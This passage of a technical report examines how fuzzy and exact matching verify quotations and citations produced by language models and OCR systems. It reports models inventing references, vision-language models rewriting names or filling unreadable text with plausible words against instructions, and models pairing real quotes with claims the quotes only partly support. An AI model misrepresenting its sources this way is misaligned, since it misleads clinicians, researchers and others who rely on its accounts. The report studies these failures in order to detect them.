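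OpenNovelty uses the same procedure to check passages of 30 words or more that the model reports as copied from another paper. A false accept here could support an accusation of plagiarism. Human readers see both passages and decide whether there was plagiarism.

Some thresholds come from trial and error. *ChemQuests* (Amiri and Bocklitz, 2026) describes a set of chemistry questions and answers that a language model wrote from 155 papers. The pipeline first ran the PDFs through OCR. It then looked for an exact match for each answer and, if it found none, accepted a similarity above 80%, which the paper calls an empirical threshold. This kept 952 of the 1,550 pairs.

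Amiri and Bocklitz reviewed a random 10% (about 95) of the pairs they kept and estimated that more than 95% were accurate. This gives some idea of the false accepts, but they report no review of the 598 pairs they discarded, so the number of false rejects is unknown. Some of the discarded pairs may have been faithful answers from badly read pages. The review also doesn't show how many near-matches contained a wrong number, which matters in chemistry because a temperature or concentration can be the whole answer.

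Hikal and colleagues give more specific reasons for their threshold of 0.9. The models that marked the passages changed capital letters, added spaces and cut words off at the edges. But normalisation can remove the first two differences without allowing any other edits, so only the third needs some tolerance. Another team, also called Zhang and colleagues, uses no similarity threshold to check clinical quotes.

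A calibration can also be circular. *Tiny QA Benchmark++* (2025) presents a small set of questions for quickly testing language models and accepts an answer if its edit-distance score against the reference is high enough. The paper chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. That threshold was 0.95, with a perfect F1 of 1.

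However, the calibration counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a fuzzy match could only score perfectly by behaving like an exact match. A threshold of 0.95 has that effect for any answer shorter than 20 characters. The test therefore can't show whether tolerating small differences helps. The paper's summary tables use 0.75 instead, partly to follow common practice. At that threshold, "1913" passes when the reference is "1912", because one edit in four characters gives a score of exactly 0.75.

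*A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* also caps its 15% allowance at ten words. The cap takes effect at about 67 words, so a 200-word passage may have 10 wrong words instead of 30. The paper reports that larger allowances made the search much slower and brought little or no benefit. This is a sensible reason for the cap, but it concerns computing time and the number of passages found, not whether the changed words were important.

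### A fixed allowance of about 100 edits

A fixed allowance has the opposite problem to a percentage, because it is loosest for short quotations. LangChain, a library for building software on language models, includes code that prompts a model to answer a question with exact quotes and then looks for each quote in the source. The search starts by allowing no edits and raises the limit by one until it finds a match. The default maximum is 100 edits, whatever the length of the quote, but the program also tries 101 because of the way the loop ends.

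A limit of 101 edits corresponds to a threshold of about 0.9 for a quote of 1,000 characters and about 0.5 for a quote of 200. A quote of 101 characters or fewer, such as the committee sentence, would match any text, because the search could delete every character and match an empty string.

The program returns only the start and end positions of the match, not the number of edits it needed, so a developer can't tell a perfect quotation from one that needed 60 edits. Recording the number of edits, or comparing the located passage with the quote again, would fix this.

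The code also inserts the quote directly into a search pattern, where some punctuation marks have special meanings. A full stop matches any character, so the quote "1.5 mg" matches "175 mg" in the source with no edits. A question mark makes the character before it optional, and an unmatched bracket can stop the search with an error. Developers normally avoid this by "escaping" the text, which makes the program treat every character literally.

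LangChain's code is still useful for highlighting the part of a document that an answer probably came from. But it instructs the model to give "correct and exact citations", and a developer could easily mistake a successful search for proof that the model supplied one.

### How well thresholds perform in tests

The clearest test of several thresholds uses the titles of academic papers. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write about scientific topics and supply references. Their measure, CiteVal, looks up each reference in CrossRef, a database of scholarly publications, and accepts it if its title is similar enough to a real paper's. They checked 115 references by hand and compared three thresholds.

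| Threshold | Invented references accepted (of 81) | Genuine references rejected (of 34) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 8 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 5 | 6 | 0.90 |

The totals of 81 and 34 and the counts in the last row follow from the reported accuracy, F1 and recall (the share of genuine references accepted). Recall at the 95% threshold was 82.4%, or 28 of 34 genuine references.

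Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% removed 16 false accepts and added only two false rejects. Raising it again to 95% removed three more false accepts but added three false rejects, mostly because of small differences such as a missing subtitle. Accuracy was the same at 90% and 95%, so Abu Ahmad and colleagues chose 90% to keep more of the genuine references.

Weighting the errors by the harm they do gives a slightly different answer. The last step, up to 95%, removes three false accepts but adds three false rejects, so 95% is the better choice whenever a false accept does more harm than a false reject. The threshold of 80% is best only if a false reject does more than eight times as much harm as a false accept. But with only 34 genuine references, a difference of three could easily be chance, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues recommend further tests before others adopt their value.

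The choice of threshold can also change a study's conclusions. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured how often models invent references, counting a reference as real if its match scored at least 80. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduced the measured rate for deepseek-v3.1 from 28.9% to 14.0%, because 1,261 of its 8,471 references scored between the two thresholds. GPT-5-nano fell from second to fifth in the ranking of models, although the paper says the top three stayed the same.

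A test can also measure only one kind of error. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that labels a reference as verified if it scores at least 80 and as a likely invention if it scores below 60. The paper tested the tool only on references known to be faulty, so a tool that rejected every reference would have gotten a perfect result. The paper acknowledges that this leaves false alarms unmeasured.

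Some false rejects score too low for any reasonable threshold to prevent. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 references from 50 survey papers about AI and classed 939 of them as "phantoms", mostly because their titles were less than 50% similar to any real title found. İlter had chosen that limit using 100 references checked by hand. But 737 of the phantoms, with an average similarity of only 37%, were probably real papers whose details were garbled when a program extracted the text from the PDF. This explanation also depends on a cut-off, because İlter attributed every score between 25% and 50% to garbled text. The paper's later title, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, raises the same doubt.

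In scanned books, an error allowance for each word can work better than one for the whole passage. Wu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models*, tested how well models find Latin passages in 724 pages of 18th-century British books. They counted a word as correctly extracted if its edit distance from the reference word was no more than 0.2 times that word's length, or about one error in five characters. As they raised the allowance, most models' F1 scores rose steeply up to about 0.2 and more slowly after that.

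This curve shows that many of the mismatches were small, but it doesn't show that the extra matches were correct. A larger allowance can add matches but is unlikely to remove any, so the scores would be expected to rise even if some of the new matches were wrong. Wu and colleagues recognise this risk and kept the allowance at 0.2 even though some scores continued to rise beyond it. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which tests whether models can extract the points on which two texts agree or conflict, likewise found that a stricter threshold lowered scores. Raising its threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 reduced Gemma-4-31B's F1 score for shared points from 61 to 56.

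One advantage of setting an allowance for each word is that words of fewer than five letters must match exactly. This applies to the Latin *non* ("not"), and would apply to "not", "15" and "12" in the committee sentence. A candidate with a 75 mg dose would therefore contain a wrong word, however long the quotation was. Longer words are less safe, since the rule treats *amavit* ("he loved") and *amabit* ("he will love"), which differ by one letter out of six, as the same word. The rule also rejects some scanning errors, such as "rng" for "mg".

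But Wu and colleagues lose this advantage for numbers, because their program deletes all digits before comparing the texts. Deleting them makes sense when the aim is to find Latin, since OCR often leaves stray footnote numbers in the text. In a check of facts, it would make a 15 mg dose and a 75 mg dose identical.

**Neither the reference test nor the Latin test included planted changes of meaning.** The false accepts in the reference test were invented titles that resembled real ones, and the Latin test did not count false accepts. CiteVal ignores the year, authors and journal because they often differ from CrossRef's records, for instance when a preprint and the published paper have different years or a reference abbreviates the journal's name. A reference with the right title and the wrong year therefore passes at any threshold. Both tests help to choose a threshold for their own task,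 but they do not show how often a threshold of 0.9 would accept a wrong dose.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) has a sounder procedure for choosing a threshold. It uses RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people have marked the passages that conflict with the source or have no basis in it. The paper chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on 15,090 responses and then applied it unchanged to another 2,700, which prevents the threshold from being fitted to the test. It also compared the fuzzy check with an exact one that extracted claims in the same way, so that any difference came from the matching. However, the threshold with the best F1 score may not be the one whose errors do the least harm, and an overall score doesn't show how the check handles small changes. To measure that, a developer would need to take faithful quotations, change one digit or remove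 one "not" in each, add realistic scanning errors to both the original and altered versions, and count the check's mistakes at every threshold.

For numbers alone, some evidence suggests that strict comparison causes few false rejects. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) compares the numerical results of model-written programs with trusted values. Narrowing the permitted difference removed a meaningful share of the false accepts but few of the correct results. In a sample of 100 rejected results, 89 were real errors, eight were correct answers in the wrong form and three came from ambiguous questions. Some wrong programs still passed because their results were close to the right number. However, these numbers came straight from a computer, and scanning would corrupt some of them.

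### When the match only finds a place in the source

A loose threshold does little harm if the program uses the match only to find a passage and then copies the text from the source. *MedSlice* (Davis, Sounack and colleagues, 2025) used language models to find sections of doctors' notes, such as the recent history of an illness. The model writes only the first five and last five words of the section. The program finds phrases in the note that are more than 80% similar to these and copies everything from the first phrase to the last.

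Davis and colleagues found that the models seldom reproduced all five words exactly, so an exact match would have missed many sections. Five English words have about 30 characters, so the threshold allows about six edits. That would accept "75 mg" where the note has "15 mg", but the reader still sees 15 mg because the text comes from the note, so the mistake can do harm only if it leads the program to the wrong place.

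The best model achieved an F1 score of 0.92 on notes from two cancer groups and 0.85 on notes from another institution. Its most common error was to include too much or too little text. Leaving text out is a serious fault if the missing part contains an allergy, but a stricter threshold would not make the model stop in the right place.

*FLAWS* (2025) uses an even lower threshold to decide whether a language model has found an error planted in a scientific paper. It compares the passage the model points to with the passage that contains the error, and accepts a word-level similarity above 0.5. *FLAWS* set this value by hand on a few examples to match human judgement. Half the words may differ because a model can point to the right error but quote a little more or less of the sentence around it.

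The threshold can affect which errors stay in a test. *FLAWS* removed the errors that a model had found too easily, which left 39% of those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 7% of those planted by GPT-5. With a stricter threshold, fewer errors would have counted as found and more would have stayed in the test.

Loose matching is safe in these cases only if nobody treats a match as a check of the model's own words. For example, a hospital assistant might give a dose of 75 mg and link to the guideline sentence, which lists 15 mg. The loose match has found the right sentence, but the dose in the answer is wrong, and readers will notice only if they follow the link.

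## What do scanning and text extraction do to a comparison?

A checker usually works from text that another program extracted from a scan or PDF, and that program makes mistakes. A garbled word usually leads to a false reject. A wrong number that looks normal is worse, because even an exact match can then confirm a figure that isn't on the page.

### Where the noise comes from

OCR programs can confuse similar shapes beyond those in the scan variant of the committee sentence, such as "d" and "cl", especially in small type. A PDF made on a computer needs no OCR, but Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini (2026) point out in *The OLMOCR Project* that the format stores characters and their positions instead of running prose. The extraction program has to work out where words end and which line comes next. It may lose joined letters, so that "confirmed" comes out as "con rmed". It may also keep the hyphens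 at line ends, or put a page number in the middle of a sentence that continues on the next page.

Columns can lower the score even more. Suppose the committee sentence breaks after "approve the" in the left-hand column, and the program reads straight across the page. If the line in the next column has 30 characters, those characters and an extra space land in the middle of the sentence. A faithful quotation then scores only 1 − 31/97 = 0.68 against that stretch of text, although the program read every letter correctly. The quotation with the wrong dose scored 0.985 against a clean source.

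### Character error rate

The usual measure of OCR quality is the *character error rate* (CER), which is the edit distance between the transcription and the true text, divided by the length of the true text. If an OCR program turns the committee sentence into the scan variant, it makes 5 errors in 66 characters, a CER of 7.6%. The *word error rate* (WER) is the same calculation with whole words. Three of the 13 words are wrong, so the WER is 23%.

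If the program instead reads 15 as 75 and gets everything else right, the CER is only 1.5%. By this measure, the transcription with the wrong dose is five times better than the one with harmless garbling. On a page of 2,000 characters, one wrong digit gives a CER of 0.05%. If the page has 20 digits, the program could get all of them wrong and still have a CER of 1%.

Character error rate was designed to compare OCR systems, and does so reasonably well when their errors are of similar kinds. A checker can't use it to tell whether a particular number is right.

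### The copiers that changed numbers

An error can enter a document even before OCR. In July 2013, David Kriesel noticed that a scanned construction plan showed a room of about 22 square metres next to a much larger room labelled 14. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes how he traced the error to the copier. OCR was switched off, so the copier had changed the image of the number.

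The same fault turned a 65 into an 85 in a table of costs. The error was noticed only because the numbers in such tables normally rise from row to row. One copier model made the same mistakes every time, while another produced different numbers on each of three runs.

The error came from how the copier saved space. It cut the page image into small patches, grouped the ones that looked alike, and stored one patch per group to use in place of the others. If it grouped a 6 with an 8, a sharp, well-formed 8 could appear where the 6 had been. In effect, the copier used a fuzzy match that was too tolerant and overwrote the source with the result.

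The image format, JBIG2, also allows a lossless version of this method, which stores the differences between each original patch and the shared one so that software can restore the original. Kriesel could not inspect Xerox's code, but he thinks the company did not store these differences.

Xerox's support staff had not heard of the problem. On 6 August, a vice president told Kriesel that the company knew characters could change at the "normal" quality setting, and that the manuals mentioned it. Xerox recommended a higher setting, but Kriesel reproduced the fault at that setting too. On 12 August, the company confirmed a bug that had affected every compression setting for eight years. Ten days later, it began releasing patches for hundreds of thousands of machines. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned JBIG2 for archiving in March 2015.

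No text comparison could have caught these errors. An OCR program that read 85 from the scan read it correctly, a second OCR program would have read the same number, and a quotation of 85 would match exactly. A rule about the content, such as that the costs should be in ascending order, could raise suspicion, but only the paper original could confirm the correct number.

### Garbled errors and fluent errors

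Traditional OCR programs such as Tesseract mainly recognise the shapes of characters, so their mistakes are often easy to spot. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes an image of the page and generates the text piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes an answer. Its output depends on both the marks on the page and which words usually go together. This context can help it identify a half-legible word in faint print, but can also lead it to produce a plausible word that isn't on the page.

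*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 system configurations on 175 pages from Uruguay's Berrutti archive. The archive holds microfilmed documents, mostly typewritten reports by government agencies during the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Human rights investigators use such archives to identify victims, so a wrong name can do harm.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
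|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 (reasoning mode) | General-purpose VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Surya-OCR | VLM specialised for OCR | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median CER, at 1.72%, but its mean of 11.17% was slightly higher than DocTR's, so the worse half of its pages must have averaged more than 20%. Some VLMs skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating the same characters, often where the original had a long row of dots. A checker would reject almost every faithful quotation from such a page, even if the system's median was low.

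CER clearly reflects those failures but barely changes with the fluent errors that Gardella and colleagues found when they read the transcriptions. VLMs replaced people's names with those of other people and swapped one country for another, mostly where the scan was clearly legible. They also added names to lists. Changing "Uruguay" to "Paraguay", for instance, would take three edits, or 0.15% of a 2,000-character page.

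Systems that accepted instructions were prompted not to invent missing text and to mark anything unreadable. Most of the VLMs still produced plausible words for regions that contained no recoverable text. Different models produced different words, which suggests that the words came from the models' predictions and not from faint traces on the film.

The models also corrected some, but not all, of the original typists' spelling mistakes. Such a correction can cause a false reject if a historian faithfully quotes the misspelling. Gardella and colleagues give examples of all these errors but no counts, so their study doesn't show how often a VLM changes a name.

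### Tests with deliberately altered text

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) measured how far VLMs replace the text on a page with more likely text. The researchers took 1,455 single-page texts in English, Chinese and Korean, changed about 5% of the characters and turned the results into clean page images. One version scrambled the letters inside words, another used similar-looking letters, and a third replaced words with random characters. The altered text was the correct transcription, so "fixing" a word counted as an error.

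On the English pages, the alterations raised the WER of the two traditional systems, Tesseract and docTR, by at most 0.72 percentage points. WER rose by 0.1 to 3.4 points for VLMs specialised for OCR and by up to 6.9 points for general-purpose VLMs. But it rose by no more than 0.23 points for Google's Gemini-3-Flash, so a general-purpose model can transcribe unlikely text faithfully. Most of the other general-purpose models tested were small, with about four billion parameters or fewer.

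olmOCR-2-7B restored the ordinary spelling in 59% of its errors on scrambled words. The share was 27% for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for Tesseract, docTR and Gemini-3-Flash. These are percentages of errors, not of all scrambled words. olmOCR-2-7B got about 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored roughly 3% of them.

Scrambling some words also led models to misread words that Lee and colleagues had not altered. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on the original pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words on pages where other words were scrambled. Accuracy on the original pages doesn't predict this effect. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both got 0.35% of words wrong on those pages, but on the scrambled pages they got 0.41% and 2.18% of the unaltered words wrong, respectively.

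An instruction to copy everything exactly and correct nothing cut the extra errors that scrambling caused in Qwen3-VL-4B from 2.04 to 1.07 percentage points. But it also raised the model's WER on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. For documents with few misspellings, the instruction could therefore cause more errors than it prevents.

Lee and colleagues altered only words of at least four letters, so they never tested the changes that matter most in the committee sentence, which are changes to a number or the word "not". In a separate test on single words, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 4.9% of scrambled words but no words made of random letters, probably because no familiar word was close enough to restore. A product code may be safe for the same reason. A dose is less like a random string, since some doses are much more common than others, and the study doesn't show how often a VLM would replace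 an unusual dose with a common one.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, ran a similar test on Ancient Greek and Arabic. They compared five VLMs with Tesseract and with Kraken, a traditional recogniser trained on the same kinds of books. They used real scans of 90 Greek and 140 Arabic pages. For the test with altered characters, they rendered clean images so they knew exactly what was on each page.

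| System | Median CER on scans, Greek | Median CER on scans, Arabic | Rise with altered characters, Greek | Rise with altered characters, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Tesseract | 7.5% | 24.6% | 6.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Five VLMs | 4.1% to 8.0% | 10.5% to 20.8% | 12.6 to 42.5 points | 10.6 to 26.2 points |

On the real scans, the type of system mattered less than its training. Kraken came first or tied for first in both languages, while Tesseract did worse than most of the VLMs in Greek and all of them in Arabic. When characters were altered, the performance of every VLM dropped more than that of either traditional system. Changing the word order had little effect, so the difficulty came from unfamiliar strings of letters rather than odd sentences.

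This doesn't prove that the VLMs were guessing. Karamolegkou and colleagues note that the models may be worse at reading unfamiliar letter sequences. The researchers also measured how much the Greek output of three VLMs depended on the image. olmOCR-2-7B relied less on the image when it substituted a fluent word than when it confused two letters, which is consistent with guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B did the opposite. A model can therefore produce a wrong but fluent word by misreading the page as well as by ignoring it.

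The CER figures in these studies aren't directly comparable, because each study normalised the text differently. Gardella and colleagues kept line-end hyphens and accents, while Karamolegkou and colleagues rejoined hyphenated words. Ignoring the Greek accents would have cut Qwen3-VL-2B's median CER from 8.0% to 4.0%.

### A match with the extracted text

An exact match shows that a quotation agrees with the extracted text, but not that it agrees with the page. If a page of minutes correctly gives a dose as 15 mg, the result of the check still depends on both the extraction and the quotation.

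| Extracted text | Quotation | Exact match | Result, judged by the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rng | 15 mg | Rejects | False reject |
| 75 mg | 15 mg | Rejects | False reject |
| 75 mg | 75 mg | Accepts | False accept |

The last case is likely when the language model that writes the quotation reads the same extracted text as the checker. The model can copy that text perfectly and still give the wrong dose. A stricter threshold or a better comparison will not help, because the two strings are identical.

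The second case affects the rule of flagging any quotation in which one digit has replaced another. In the earlier hospital example, this rule worked well partly because scanning rarely turned one digit into another. Suppose a VLM did so in 5% of the faithful quotations instead of 0.5%, while the quotations came from people reading the paper originals. The rule would flag 490 faithful quotations along with the 200 altered ones. About 29% of the flagged quotations would be altered, still far above the 4.8% needed to justify a flag, but the pharmacists would have much more to look up.

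A developer can catch some extraction errors by running two different OCR systems and having a person check any number on which their outputs differ. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining systems because traditional programs and VLMs seem to fail in different places, though they have not tested this. Both systems can still misread a damaged digit in the same way, and comparing their outputs would not reveal a number that the scanner had already changed.

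Cleaning up the extracted text with a language model is riskier. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked a model to correct transcriptions without seeing the page images. This significantly improved the results of four of the seven systems in Greek but made six of the seven worse in Arabic. Even a successful correction only makes the text more plausible, since the model can't see whether the page has 15 or 75. A checker that uses corrected text should therefore also keep the original extraction and the page image.

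### Pass-or-fail tests for phrases

Another way to judge extracted text is to test whether it contains the parts that matter. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the olmOCR models, built a benchmark of about 7,000 pass-or-fail tests on 1,400 PDF documents. Some check that a phrase is present, or that unwanted text, such as a page number, is absent. Others check the order of passages, the position of values in a table or the appearance of a formula.

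Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini give an example in which edit distance ranks two transcriptions of a table in the wrong order. The first uses different formatting code but looks identical to the original, and its edit distance is 32.08. The second has a distance of only 3.70, but it puts a score of 0.4 in the column for the model's size. The pass-or-fail test correctly accepts the first and rejects the second.

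The phrase tests are less strict than their descriptions suggest. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR*, write that phrases must "appear exactly", and the 2026 paper also refers to exact phrases. But each test in the published data has a limit called `max_diffs`. According to Voxel51's *olmOCR-Bench*, a guide to the dataset, this is the maximum number of edits allowed in a fuzzy match, and only a limit of zero requires an exact match after normalisation. EvalScope's *olmOCR-Bench*, which documents another version of the benchmark, also calls these limits fuzzy-matching thresholds and says they follow the official code.

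One test in a data file committed by jakep-allenai checks whether one sentence comes before another and allows up to four edits. The second sentence lists the five values 0.058, 0.085, 0.096, 0.058 and 0.095. It has 83 characters, so the limit corresponds to a similarity threshold of about 0.95. Four edits are enough to swap the first two values, or to get one digit wrong in four of the five. This tolerance makes sense in a test of reading order, where a misread digit shouldn't count as a misplaced sentence, but it would be a poor way to check the values themselves.

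For the committee's minutes, a developer could require "15 mg dose" with a limit of zero and add a test that "75 mg dose" is absent. Someone has to read each page and choose the phrases in advance, so such tests suit a sample of pages better than a whole archive. They also don't detect a wrong number in a sentence that nobody chose to test.

Pass-or-fail tests also do not reliably detect rewriting. On a page with ordinary spelling, a model that replaces unlikely words with likely ones will usually produce the expected phrase. The developers of olmOCR-2-7B trained it with such tests as rewards, yet in the study by Lee and colleagues, restored words made up a larger share of its errors than of any other model's. To catch this behaviour, the tests would have to include pages with misspellings, rare names and unusual numbers.

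The November 2025 version of olmOCR passed 82.3% of the benchmark's tests overall but only 47.5% of those on old scans, which are mainly historical letters and typewritten documents from the Library of Congress. Poznanski and colleagues found that training on the tests helped little with these pages, which they attribute to badly degraded text being hard to recognise. Exact matching would probably reject many faithful quotations from such documents.

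## How well does it work to require exact quotes?

Exact matching is most practical when the writer and the checker work from the same clean text, as when a language model answers questions about documents in its prompt. A developer can then require an exact quote for every claim and reject any quote that doesn't match. The best models now almost always meet this requirement, but their quotes often support only part of the claim.

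### Fourteen models and four guidelines

*Verifiable by Construction*, the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, tested 14 models from six companies on 222 questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. For each subsection, it wrote a direct lookup, a question about a particular patient, and a question about how to discuss the options with a patient. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the relevant guideline sections once for each question, and every model received the same sections, so differences between the models' results could not come from differences in search.

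The instructions asked the model for two or three short sentences. After each claim, the model had to add a marker that named a guideline section and copied a short passage from it. Simple rules then checked whether each claim had a quote and whether the quote appeared in the named section. For claims with a genuine quote, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged how much of the claim the quotes supported.

These conditions favoured the models, because the guidelines contained the answers and their text had no scanning errors. The tables and figures are a partial exception because GPT-4o had turned them into text, so a quote from a table could exactly match a transcription error.

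### What normalisation rescued

The table shows how eight of the models did, as percentages of the quotes they supplied. Small discrepancies in the totals come from rounding.

| Model | Quotes | Exact match | Match after normalisation | Match with an ellipsis | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
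| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 807 | 90.0% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 676 | 88.5% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 713 | 61.7% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 450 | 55.8% | 3.1% | 7.3% | 33.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8% | 23.9% | 0.3% | 31.0% |

Normalisation made the most difference for Claude Haiku 4.5. 23.9% of the model's quotes matched only after normalisation, so a strict character-for-character test would have rejected them. For Claude Opus 5, only about five quotes needed normalisation to match.

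The rule allowing ellipses, which can hide a missing "not", was hardly needed. For ten of the 14 models, it accounted for at most 0.1% of quotes. A developer could forbid ellipses with almost no downside and ask for two separate quotes instead.

About 240 of Haiku's quotes and 150 of GPT-4.1-mini's still failed. Zhang and colleagues don't classify these failures, so it's unclear how many contained a wrong number and how many only lacked a "the". Some may even be word-for-word copies from another section, because the check searches only the section the model named. When a clean source is available, it is safer to have the model copy the passage again, or to have a program insert the source's words, than to allow a fuzzy match.

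A strict rule about where quotes go can also make a model look worse. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its quotes at the end of the answer, but the study credited each quote only to the nearest claim before it. Under that rule, 36.3% of the model's claims had a genuine quote, compared with 63.2% if each quote could cover up to five claims. The stricter rule is still reasonable, because a clinician who sees five sentences followed by five quotes has to work out which quote goes with which sentence.

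### Genuine quotes that support only part of a claim

The study tested separately whether the quotes were genuine and whether they supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. It tied for first in copying quotes accurately and came eighth of 14 in supporting its claims.

In the paper's main example, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The accompanying quote covers the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting time. Zhang and colleagues call this an *unsupported addition*, meaning that the quote supports only some of the statements in the claim.

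In another example, GLM-5.2 gave dose ranges for two cholesterol-lowering statins, 40 to 80 mg for atorvastatin and 20 to 40 mg for rosuvastatin. The guideline sentence it quoted mentions both drugs but gives no dose for either. A clinician who sees a real quote next to these numbers might easily assume that the quote contains them.

Opus 5's genuine quotes did not fully support 401 of its claims. Of these, 347 added something that the quote didn't support. Another 40 made a recommendation stronger, for instance by changing "should" to "must". Nine applied a recommendation to a wider group of patients, and five turned an association into a cause. A quote check can't detect any of these changes, because they are in the model's own sentence and the quote is intact.

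Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims had at least one genuine quote. The quotes supported no part of the claim in only 118 of these cases and contradicted it in two. So in this setting, an exact quote was good evidence that the guideline said something relevant, but weak evidence that it supported the whole claim.

The 37.1% figure is probably somewhat low. Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeat runs. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Both agreed with all 30 "fully supported" verdicts, but of the 30 claims the judge rated "partially supported", one researcher considered four fully supported and the other considered five fully supported. If the judge was equally strict with Opus 5, the true figure for the first run would be about 46%. A different judge, Grok 4.3, was even stricter. All of these adjustments are much smaller than the gap of about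 60 points.

### Why the quotes fell short

The models had often read the missing evidence but not quoted it. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each claim with an unsupported addition, along with the guideline sections the original model had read, and asked it to copy a passage that supported the addition. A program then checked that the passage was genuine. The search found passages for 316 of 345 such claims by Opus 5. Counting those claims as supported would raise Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%.

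That estimate may be optimistic, because the program confirmed that each passage existed but no second judge checked whether it supported the missing point. The search found nothing for 29 claims, about 4% of those Opus 5 made. These are the most likely to contain something the model invented, but a reader who sees only the original quotes can't tell them apart from the 316.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. They asked for a "SHORT" passage, so a model that quoted half a recommendation was partly following them. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with one change, asking for a passage that supports every point in the claim. Quotes became about 27% longer on average, and most models supported more of their claims.

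| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims its quotes fully supported | Same, after asking for full support | Same, after searching for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% | 88.4% |
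| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 29.3% |

The first, second and last columns of figures show results with the original instructions. GPT-4.1-mini was the only model that got worse with the new instructions, because it attached genuine quotes to fewer claims.

Long sentences explain some of the remaining difference between models, because they contain more details to support. More than half of Opus 5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, and the quotes fully supported only 28.1% of these, compared with 59.3% of its claims under 25 words. But GPT-5.4's quotes fully supported 72.1% of its long claims, so a model can write long sentences and still quote enough. A developer can easily improve support by asking for shorter claims and fuller quotes, without changing the matching rule.

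### Training models to quote

Developers can also train models to quote instead of instructing them to. An early example, GopherCite (2022), from the AI company DeepMind, learned to support its answers with verbatim quotes. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2025) introduced Quote-Tuning, which trains a model to reuse wording from Wikipedia when it answers without being given a document.

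Quote-Tuning needs no human labels. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each by how much of it appears in Wikipedia. The program then picks two answers of similar length, one with clearly more quoted text than the other, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one that quotes more. If the lengths were allowed to differ, the model might learn to write longer answers instead of quoting more.

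The score, called QUIP, is the share of an answer's 25-character strings that occur in the chosen collection of texts:

QUIP = (25-character strings found in the collection) / (all 25-character strings in the answer)

The strings overlap, so a 66-character answer contains 42 of them. On questions that people had typed into Google, training raised the average score of Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, from 34.9% to 54.5%. Just telling the model to use information from Wikipedia raised it to 36.2%. The trained model also quoted more on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, scoring 41.4%, up from 26.8%.

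In one example, the model was asked who had won the most Most Valuable Player awards in American professional basketball. Before training, it answered LeBron James and scored 3.9% on QUIP. After training, it correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, reused Wikipedia's wording about his six awards, and scored 60.6%. The paper also found that the trained model did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

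QUIP is a reasonable measure of how much a model quotes, but it would be a bad check of a single sentence. Suppose the collection contains the committee sentence and nothing else that resembles it. One wrong character stops every string that includes it from matching, so the version with a 75 mg dose scores 40%. The version without "not" scores 55%, and the one with the wrong date scores 67%. The harmless scan scores 14%, because its errors are spread across the sentence. As with edit distance, any threshold low enough to accept the scan also accepts all three false versions.

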